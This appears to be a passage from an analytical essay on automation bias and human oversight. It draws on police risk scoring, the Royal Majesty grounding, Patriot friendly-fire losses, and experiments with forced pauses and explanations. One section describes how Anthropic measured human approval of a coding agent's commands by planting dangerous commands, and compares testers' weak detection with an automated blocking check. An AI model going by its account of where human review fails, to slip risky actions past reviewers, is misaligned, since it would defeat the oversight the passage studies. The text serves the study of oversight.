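The first force cuts the system's errors by two-thirds, and the second makes more errors than it would by accepting every score. (The example assumes that any change to a wrong score corrects it.) To tell the forces apart, an auditor would need to know what officers do when the score is wrong.

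Police records make it hard to tell whether a high risk score was wrong. If a woman with a high score receives protection and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. An attack on someone with a low score is much clearer evidence of an error.

Officers may also keep a score they disagree with because they fear the blame that Meyer described. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that people may also feel unqualified to challenge a system. The record shows the same agreement in these cases as when an officer is biased or persuaded by the score.

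EDPS also describes HART, a system that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. It treats officers' frequent agreement with HART as a classic case of automation bias, although frequent agreement is weak evidence of that here too. Its advice is easier to defend. EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were making the decisions alone when operators rely heavily on its recommendations. This is a sensible precaution whatever the officers' reasons for agreeing.

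### Approving a coding agent's actions

Software companies can record their users' decisions in much more detail. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes code and runs commands on a user's computer. When it asks a user to approve a command, it has already chosen a task and a procedure, so only execution, the last step on the ladder, still depends on the user.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from reviewing each action to stepping in when they need to.

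That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether supervision got better or worse. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so she has less need to interrupt. After she switches to automatic approval, she may raise the same objections by interrupting. The Decoder adds that experienced users set more ambitious tasks, which could give them more to correct. People who complete 750 sessions also probably liked the product from the start.

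Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting required manual approval, so some of the change in approval settings may reflect users' preferences. Within the company, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which could mean that staff had become complacent or that the agent needed less help.

A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that people examine plans more carefully than commands, though they may also reject a sound plan because they want something else. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate is ambiguous in the same way as the Spanish officers' 95%.

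Anthropic resolved some of the ambiguity by planting errors. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue".

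So most of these testers were not really checking. But they were working in a test environment, where a destroyed file did them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own code. The decline may have occurred because testers grew tired of checking, or because those who reached 50 requests included more people who had been clicking quickly all along.

Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands through an automated check called auto mode, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The breakdown below is inferred from Anthropic's figures.

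| | Tester refused the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A tester and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The dangerous commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to notice too, so human review is a weaker backup than one would expect from its average catch rate.

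The comparison favours auto mode partly because it leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053, so a fair comparison would also show how often auto mode and the testers refused harmless commands. Anthropic measured its own product and published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The article also compares real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the planted test because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes, but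 these reviewers would need to be much more careful than its testers were.

### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

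The ship normally got its position from GPS. About 52 minutes after it left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not correct for drift, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea slowly pushed the ship off its route. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position, and the map on the bridge kept showing the ship on its intended track.

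The supplied judgement was about the state of the system, namely that the ship was on track. During the last four hours, the officers had several opportunities to discover that this was wrong.

| Time | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6:45 pm | A radar target appeared where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took it for that buoy, though glare prevented him from seeing it |
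| About 8:30 pm | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action |
| 9:45 pm | The captain asked about the second buoy, which nobody had seen | The second officer said that he had seen it |
| Soon after 10:10 pm | A lookout reported blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action |
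| 10:20 pm | The ship veered sharply | The second officer switched to manual steering, and the ship grounded five minutes later |

The first radar target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the traffic lanes. By coincidence, it appeared when and where the chief officer expected the right one. He identified the buoy partly from the displayed position, and the buoy then seemed to confirm that position. When he told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy, his report sounded like separate evidence that the ship was on course.

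Other apparent checks had the same fault. The captain required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead-reckoning position and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same speed and heading data, so they agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

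The ship had an independent check on its position, a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position from radio signals sent by stations on land. The receiver showed the correct position after the grounding, and investigators found no evidence that it had failed during the voyage. The crew skipped the step of going back to observation and establishing the ship's position from Loran-C, the lights or the depth of the water.

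The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and found that the positions they showed were only about a mile apart. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking the receivers. He may have misread the Loran-C, misremembered the comparison or given an inaccurate account to protect himself. Pilots in simulators have remembered confirming cues that were never there, so he could have been honestly mistaken.

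The second officer said he had reported seeing the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar might not have picked it up. Like the plant operators who blamed a faulty meter, he explained away the observation that didn't fit. But he also deliberately misled the captain, contrary to standing orders, so automation bias alone doesn't explain his conduct.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how he could have dismissed each warning separately and still been badly wrong overall. Suppose that the chance of a serious GPS error is one in 10,000, that a missing buoy is 10 times as likely when the position is wrong, and that the red lights and the discoloured water are each 20 times as likely. No warning on its own raises the chance of an error above about 0.2%. If the warnings are otherwise unrelated, together they multiply the odds of an error by 4,000,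 raising the chance to about 29%.

Even a 0.2% chance of a $7 million loss would have justified a check, since the expected loss is about $14,000. The Loran-C receiver was in the chart room just behind the bridge, so the second officer could have checked it with almost no effort, unlike an operator who has ten minutes to save a reactor.

The officers had learned a different shortcut on previous voyages, which was to recognise bad position data by its visible and audible signs. When the GPS signal had failed before, the map had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. Neither happened this time. The alarm was supposed to back up the officers' own monitoring of the receiver, but they had come to rely on it instead, which the NTSB calls a "primary/backup inversion".

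The receiver warned of the lost signal by chirping for one second and then displaying "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen for the rest of the voyage. All the watch officers said they had not seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant and must have looked at the screen each time they plotted a position from it. The receiver was too far from the main console for an officer to hear or see the warning easily, and the installer had not connected an available external alarm.

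The console gave no warning of the failure because two manufacturers' designs were mismatched. Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, had programmed it to label its data invalid during dead reckoning. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to read that label. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank data or an unchanging position, and had not been told that this one would switch to dead reckoning. Each design made sense given its maker's assumptions, but nobody had tested the two together for this failure. The autopilot also received Loran-C data, but its designers had not programmed it to compare that data with the GPS position.

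Training and organisation also contributed. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the cruise line, explains that the second officer had learned the system from manuals and from watching and working with colleagues in routine conditions, so he probably had little experience of malfunctions. The cruise line had not bought the manufacturer's classroom and simulator training. The depth alarm was still at zero, its harbour setting, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres, it might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

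### The Patriot friendly-fire losses

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American crew in Kuwait operating Patriot, a ground-based system that tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew had about one minute to discover its error, compared with 34 hours for the officers of the *Royal Majesty*. A Patriot unit later shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot.

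In the Tornado case, the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to The Cove, an Australian Army publication, the symbol on the operators' screen indicated a missile heading straight for them. This classification supplied the intermediate judgement, and the rules for self-defence linked it to an action. The crew could therefore go from "incoming missile" to firing without working out for themselves what the object was.

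The crew didn't skip every check. The system sent an electronic challenge known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment had failed, so it didn't answer. The crew would expect silence from an enemy missile, but also from a friendly aircraft with a fault, so in Rasmussen's terms silence was characteristic of a threat but did not define one.

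The flight itself offered better evidence. The Tornado was flying in a pair, and its path was about to change. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary of the British inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing. The crew skipped a further period of observation. A ship's officer would have lost almost nothing by observing for longer, but a crew that waits for more evidence about a real missile may be killed.

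Suppose the target is either a missile that would kill ten soldiers or an aircraft carrying two airmen. If firing always destroys the target and the crew must decide at once, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance of a missile is above one in six. A crew that trusted the classification would have put the chance far higher. The crew's most serious problem was therefore that they had little basis for judging how trustworthy this classification was.

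Patriot's classifications were less trustworthy than they could have been because its designers had programmed it with broad criteria meant to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The inquiry concluded that much narrower criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq, would have been appropriate. Broad criteria catch more kinds of missile but also mislabel more aircraft. If a system mislabels one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile, it will mislabel about two in 20,000. If the enemy fires no anti-radiation missiles, every classification of an object as one will be wrong, despite the low error rate.

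The system's general record would not have revealed this. According to the Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire accounted for 18% of Patriot engagements in the campaign. With two losses, that implies about 11 engagements in total. The others were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which fly very differently from aircraft, so success against them is little evidence that the system can tell an anti-radiation missile from a Tornado.

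The crew's training and recent experience nevertheless encouraged trust. According to the UK Ministry of Defence summary, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reports that this unit had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) explain in *The Human Side of Automation* that Patriot had defeated ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode with operators monitoring it. A quick response was sensible against such fast targets.

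After 12 years of training focused mainly on ballistic missiles, some of the skills that Patriot operators needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them "have atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). This resembles the loss of practice Bainbridge described, though the briefing attributes it to the choice of training and not directly to automation.

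The crew also lacked an independent source of information. Part of the unit's communications equipment was still on its way to the region, so they had no connection to other units that might have told them a friendly aircraft was returning. After the war, a panel of Pentagon advisers found a similar problem across the Patriot force. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the systems had too much autonomy, that methods for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and that the military could not combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors.

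Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* notes that the panel also wrote that the problem behind the friendly-fire incidents was "not exactly a surprise". If commanders knew about the weakness, they could have tightened the criteria or changed the rules for self-defence long before any crew had to decide within a minute.

### Missing cases and hindsight

Accident investigators can reconstruct a chain of events that a company's approval log would never contain, but they start work only after an accident. If another Patriot crew had doubted a false classification and waited, or another ship's officer had noticed the letters "DR" and reconnected a cable, there might have been no accident to investigate.

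Routine records cover successes as well as failures, but they usually contain only the outcome of a decision. For example, an adenoma detection rate doesn't show where a doctor looked, and a click on "approve" doesn't show whether a programmer read the command.

Investigators also judge decisions knowing the outcome. The list of warnings on the *Royal Majesty* contains only signs that the ship was near Nantucket. The second officer met them one at a time, over about two hours, among the other lights, reports and radar echoes of a normal watch. The NTSB writes that his response "should have been deliberate and straightforward", which is easier to say knowing that the red lights were on the island. But the agency found it reasonable that he did not respond when a fishing boat radioed about a cruise ship in the wrong place, because the call conveyed no urgency and gave a position far from where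 he believed he was.

Different investigators can also emphasise different causes of the same accident. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry agreed that the equipment had failed, but Caplin (2004), the minister who presented its findings to Parliament, also listed the broad classification criteria and weak rules of engagement. The accounts are compatible, but a reader of the American summary might conclude that the main remedy was more reliable IFF equipment, and would also want to change Patriot after reading the British one.

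Even a complete record may be useful only after the event. A device at the back of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge automatically logged the course reported by the GPS receiver. For almost the whole voyage, the logged course alternated between 197 degrees and zero, while the ship was steering about 336. Investigators used the log to determine when the signal failed, but nobody on the bridge appears to have noticed the discrepancy during the voyage.

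## Tests of displays, procedures and training that aim to preserve checking

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a working Loran-C receiver just behind the bridge, but they didn't use it to check their position. Designers and employers have tried various ways to get people to make such checks. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that designers should choose deliberately where in a decision to add "friction", such as a pause or a question. Their paper reports no experiment, but its decision ladder is useful for sorting the remedies that others have tested.

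| Point on the ladder | Remedy | How it might preserve checking |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | A warning that the machine is uncertain | The operator knows which diagnoses to doubt |
| Observation | A display of facts, or of how they are related | She can reach a diagnosis herself |
| Identification | An explanation of the machine's diagnosis | She has reasons that she can test |
| Identification | A forced pause, or a request for her own diagnosis first | She thinks before she agrees |
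| Every point | Training and practice | She expects failures and can still do the work herself |

### Warnings that the machine is uncertain

If people check only when they feel doubt, as Rasmussen thought, a machine could prompt doubt by flagging its low-confidence outputs. This takes little time because the operator checks only the flagged cases. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that showing a model's uncertainty has repeatedly helped people decide when to rely on it. However, flagging does not help when the AI is wrong with high confidence.

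If the strainer blocked, the cooling AI without an inlet gauge would probably diagnose a failed pump with high confidence, since its three readings would match one. EDPS recommends that systems alert a person to cases outside the conditions they can handle, but it also warns that systems often can't assess their own limits. A plant could partly avoid this problem by basing the warning on information the AI doesn't use, such as a missed strainer cleaning.

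### Facts, relationships and forward support

Rasmussen and Goodstein preferred to give operators neutral information that they could interpret for themselves. In the invented plant, a display of relationships could plot the water pressure at each point between the strainer and the reactor. If the pump failed, the pressure would stop rising at the pump, whereas if the strainer became blocked, the pressure would drop before the pump. The operator could see the difference even if no designer had thought of a blocked strainer, but she would need an inlet gauge and enough knowledge to read the plot. Evidence for such displays is mixed, as Li's trading experiments showed.

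Another approach is to support the operator's own reasoning as it develops, which Zhang calls forward reasoning. A recommendation instead encourages backward reasoning, in which people start from the machine's answer and look for objections to it.

*Beyond Recommendations* compared the two approaches in a flight simulator. Its 32 pilots had a tablet that listed nearby airports with facts such as weather and flying time. One version showed only these facts, and another recommended airports once an emergency began. A third gave continuous support, highlighting possible problems at each airport throughout the flight without recommending any. The fourth combined continuous support with recommendations.

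In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the pilots were due to land. The system favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the many other planes that would also divert there. The researchers had told pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

| Version of the tablet | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
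|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and facts alone was statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recommendations can mislead pilots than that continuous support protects them. Three of the eight pilots given recommendations ignored them at first and worked out their own options. Two of these three thought of the traffic, and none of the other five did.

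Continuous support also misled some pilots. The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, which implied a judgement that the wetness mattered. Pilots considered it unimportant but found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover.

After an engine failure, pilots decided about 99 seconds faster with continuous support, and about 85 seconds faster with recommendations, than with facts alone. In a medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Many of them had already planned where to land, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan. Preparation helped less when pilots had to interrupt their thinking to deal with the failed engine, or when they had prepared for a different kind of emergency.

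All the pilots accepted the highlights in principle, but 11 of them rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. A system that pilots like can still leave out the fact they need to choose the right response. In the invented plant, continuous support might show throughout the shift how long the reactor could go without cooling and whether the standby pump was available. The operator would then be ready to start the standby pump quickly, which is the wrong response to a blocked strainer.

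### Explanations that teach and explanations that persuade

An explanation could help an operator find a flaw in a diagnosis, or make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. Zhang's review of earlier experiments found that explanations sometimes helped people rely on AI appropriately, but more often had little effect or increased their agreement with wrong advice.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difficulty of the decision matters by asking 200 people to work out someone's profession from a short biography, with advice from an AI. For some participants, the AI also showed which features of the text had influenced its answer. These explanations reduced agreement with wrong advice in easy cases, but they became less effective as the cases got harder and tended to increase agreement with wrong advice in the hardest ones. People can test the AI's reasons if they already have a good idea of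 the answer, but otherwise they have little to go on except the AI's answer. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots had a similar problem with inaccurate advice about unfamiliar icing.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the AI chose one answer over another that the person might prefer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested such explanations with 628 people online. In each task, participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Participants did five tasks alone, then 14 with or without AI, and then five more alone. The AI was correct about 71% of the time. The results below for the last five tasks adjust for participants' performance on the first five.

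| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct on the last five tasks, without AI | Followed the AI's wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% | 59% |

Compared with ordinary explanations, explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice improved people's own skill without making their assisted decisions less accurate. This is encouraging for employers worried about loss of skill, but the test came immediately after the tasks, so it can't show whether the improvement lasted. The contrasting explanations didn't make people less likely to follow wrong advice.

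One reason may be that, when the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its answer with a likely human choice that was even worse. In the invented plant, the AI might explain why the cause was a failed pump rather than a faulty flow meter. The operator could follow that argument and still not think of a blocked strainer. An explanation that compared the pump with the strainer would lead her to the inlet gauge, but only if the designer had included the strainer as a possible cause.

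Some other evidence, including Spitzer's experiment with radiologists, is more favourable. Zhang cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues showing that explanations can reduce misplaced agreement when they make the AI's answer easier to check. An explanation that shows the operator which gauge to read may therefore be more useful than one that gives reasons for the diagnosis.

The pilots in *Beyond Recommendations* wanted this kind of information. Seventeen of the 32 asked what exactly the system took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach, while only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

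### Forced pauses

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures that interrupt a quick response and make people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", and extends the idea to AI-assisted writing.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, but people could see that ingredient in the picture, so they could quickly check the AI's answer for themselves.

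Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. These three requirements had similar effects. Across the three groups, they reduced the rate at which people chose a wrong ingredient suggested by the AI from 64% to 48%.

| When the AI missed the right ingredient | People who chose it anyway |
|---|---|
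| No AI | 49% |
| AI suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% |
| AI suggestion and explanation after a forced pause | 27% |

The pauses recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. People rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 with the pauses, compared with 2.64 when the suggestion appeared at once. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an employer who picks the design operators prefer may pick the wrong one.

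Follow-up work has been less encouraging. In the 2025 exercise experiment, people who gave their own answer first still followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the explanations were more persuasive because they argued against each person's choice. The 2026 paper on AI-assisted writing warns that too much friction can increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust.

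Giving people breaks may not be enough to keep them checking either. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people made 50 decisions with an AI, either in one session or in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. In both groups, people agreed with wrong advice more often as they gained experience and spent less time on each decision. This suggests that familiarity can reduce checking even if people aren't tired.

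### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Another reason to ask for the operator's judgement first is that the AI can't influence an answer she has already recorded, so a disagreement between them is informative. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis.

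When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgement first. The difference was smaller for findings that needed immediate treatment (67% compared with 65%), perhaps because radiologists were more careful when a mistake would have been serious.

Judging first did not noticeably increase the time radiologists spent, but they rated the AI as less useful. They revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers. When their provisional answer disagreed with the AI, they revised it about 5% of the time, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

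The procedure therefore protected their independent judgement but did little to combine it with the AI's. A hospital could get more from the procedure by gathering more evidence whenever the two disagree. In the invented plant, the rule might be to read the inlet gauge whenever the operator and the AI give different diagnoses. This would not help when both wrongly blamed the pump, and it could add a lot of work if they often disagreed. The veterinary radiologists initially disagreed with the AI on about four findings per X-ray, too many to send each one to a colleague.

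### Experiencing failures and practising without the aid

Training is meant to give people reasons to check and the skill to do it. Trainers can tell operators that a machine sometimes fails or let them experience a failure. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that trainees who had experienced rare failures of a diagnostic aid checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

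The second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues also supports this approach, because fewer students followed the final wrong diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail early on. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 20.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by contrast, lists exposure to failures, training about automation bias, and prompts to verify among the measures that have had little success. The findings may still be compatible, because the article also describes participants who made errors even though they had looked at enough information to know that the automation was wrong.

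The kind of failure used in training probably matters too. If a trainer makes the cooling AI report a failed pump while the flow is normal, operators will learn that the AI can be wrong, but not how to recognise a blocked strainer. An exercise in which only the inlet pressure contradicts the AI would teach them more. Trainers also have to include cases where the AI is right, or operators may learn to reject good advice.

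The case for regular practice without the aid is mostly indirect. Two reasons to consider it are the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres and Bainbridge's argument that people keep only the skills they use. In the earlier cost calculation, checking produced a net gain of 3 per alarm when one diagnosis in 100 was wrong, but was no longer worthwhile if the operator lost her skill. If practice prevented that loss, the plant would benefit as long as the practice cost less than 300 per 100 alarms. Practising in a simulator would let the operator keep the AI's help during real alarms.

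Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, warn that training people to do only what a procedure requires can leave them unable to adapt when the procedure doesn't fit. Operators who have practised one check for blocked strainers may be no better prepared for the next unusual fault. This supports varying the faults in training, though Hollnagel and Dekker do not test whether doing so helps.

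### When more checking does harm

Checking takes time and can lead people to reject correct advice. Fogliato and colleagues' results show both the benefit and the harm of making people judge before they see the AI's advice. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least, so the right answers are more reliable.

| When radiologists saw the AI's output | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
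|---|---|---|
| With the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| After judging for themselves | 94% | 66% |

At these rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and across all findings it was wrong 6% of the time. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally harmful, but a hospital might reasonably accept several unnecessary follow-up tests to avoid missing one life-threatening condition.

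The meal experiment implies a similar trade-off. Forced pauses raised accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI chose the wrong ingredient, but didn't significantly change overall accuracy. The overall averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same with a more accurate AI, pauses would reduce overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 21% of the time.

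How much a delay matters depends on the emergency. A 30-second pause would use a twentieth of the plant operator's ten minutes but half of the Patriot crew's one minute. Holmberg and colleagues accept that high automation with little human involvement may be better when time is short or little is at stake. A plant that requires checks could limit them to unusual conditions, as the earlier calculation suggested. It could also start the standby pump while someone reads the inlet gauge, as long as starting it did no harm and the operator didn't treat it as the end of the diagnosis.

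Mandatory procedures can also be unsafe in situations their designers didn't foresee. Hollnagel and Dekker cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer in such cases. A rule that made the operator complete every check before acting would be dangerous if the reactor was heating faster than expected.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in safety, employment and public services, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely.

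Article 14 also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of it, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the duties for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

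Warning people is a weak safeguard on its own. The students in the life-support study followed wrong advice despite a warning. There is somewhat better support for changing when people see the AI's answer or making independent evidence easier to reach.

Overseers also need the authority to act on what they find. EDPS describes how the British exams regulator used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, giving about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Similarly, an operator who finds a low inlet pressure can't prevent an accident if her manager requires her to follow the AI.

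The EDPS defines effective oversight by its results, such as preventing harm, rather than by whether a person is present. An organisation could measure these results by planting realistic errors among ordinary cases, as Anthropic did with its testers. It would need to record how many errors people catch, how often they reject correct advice, and how long they take.
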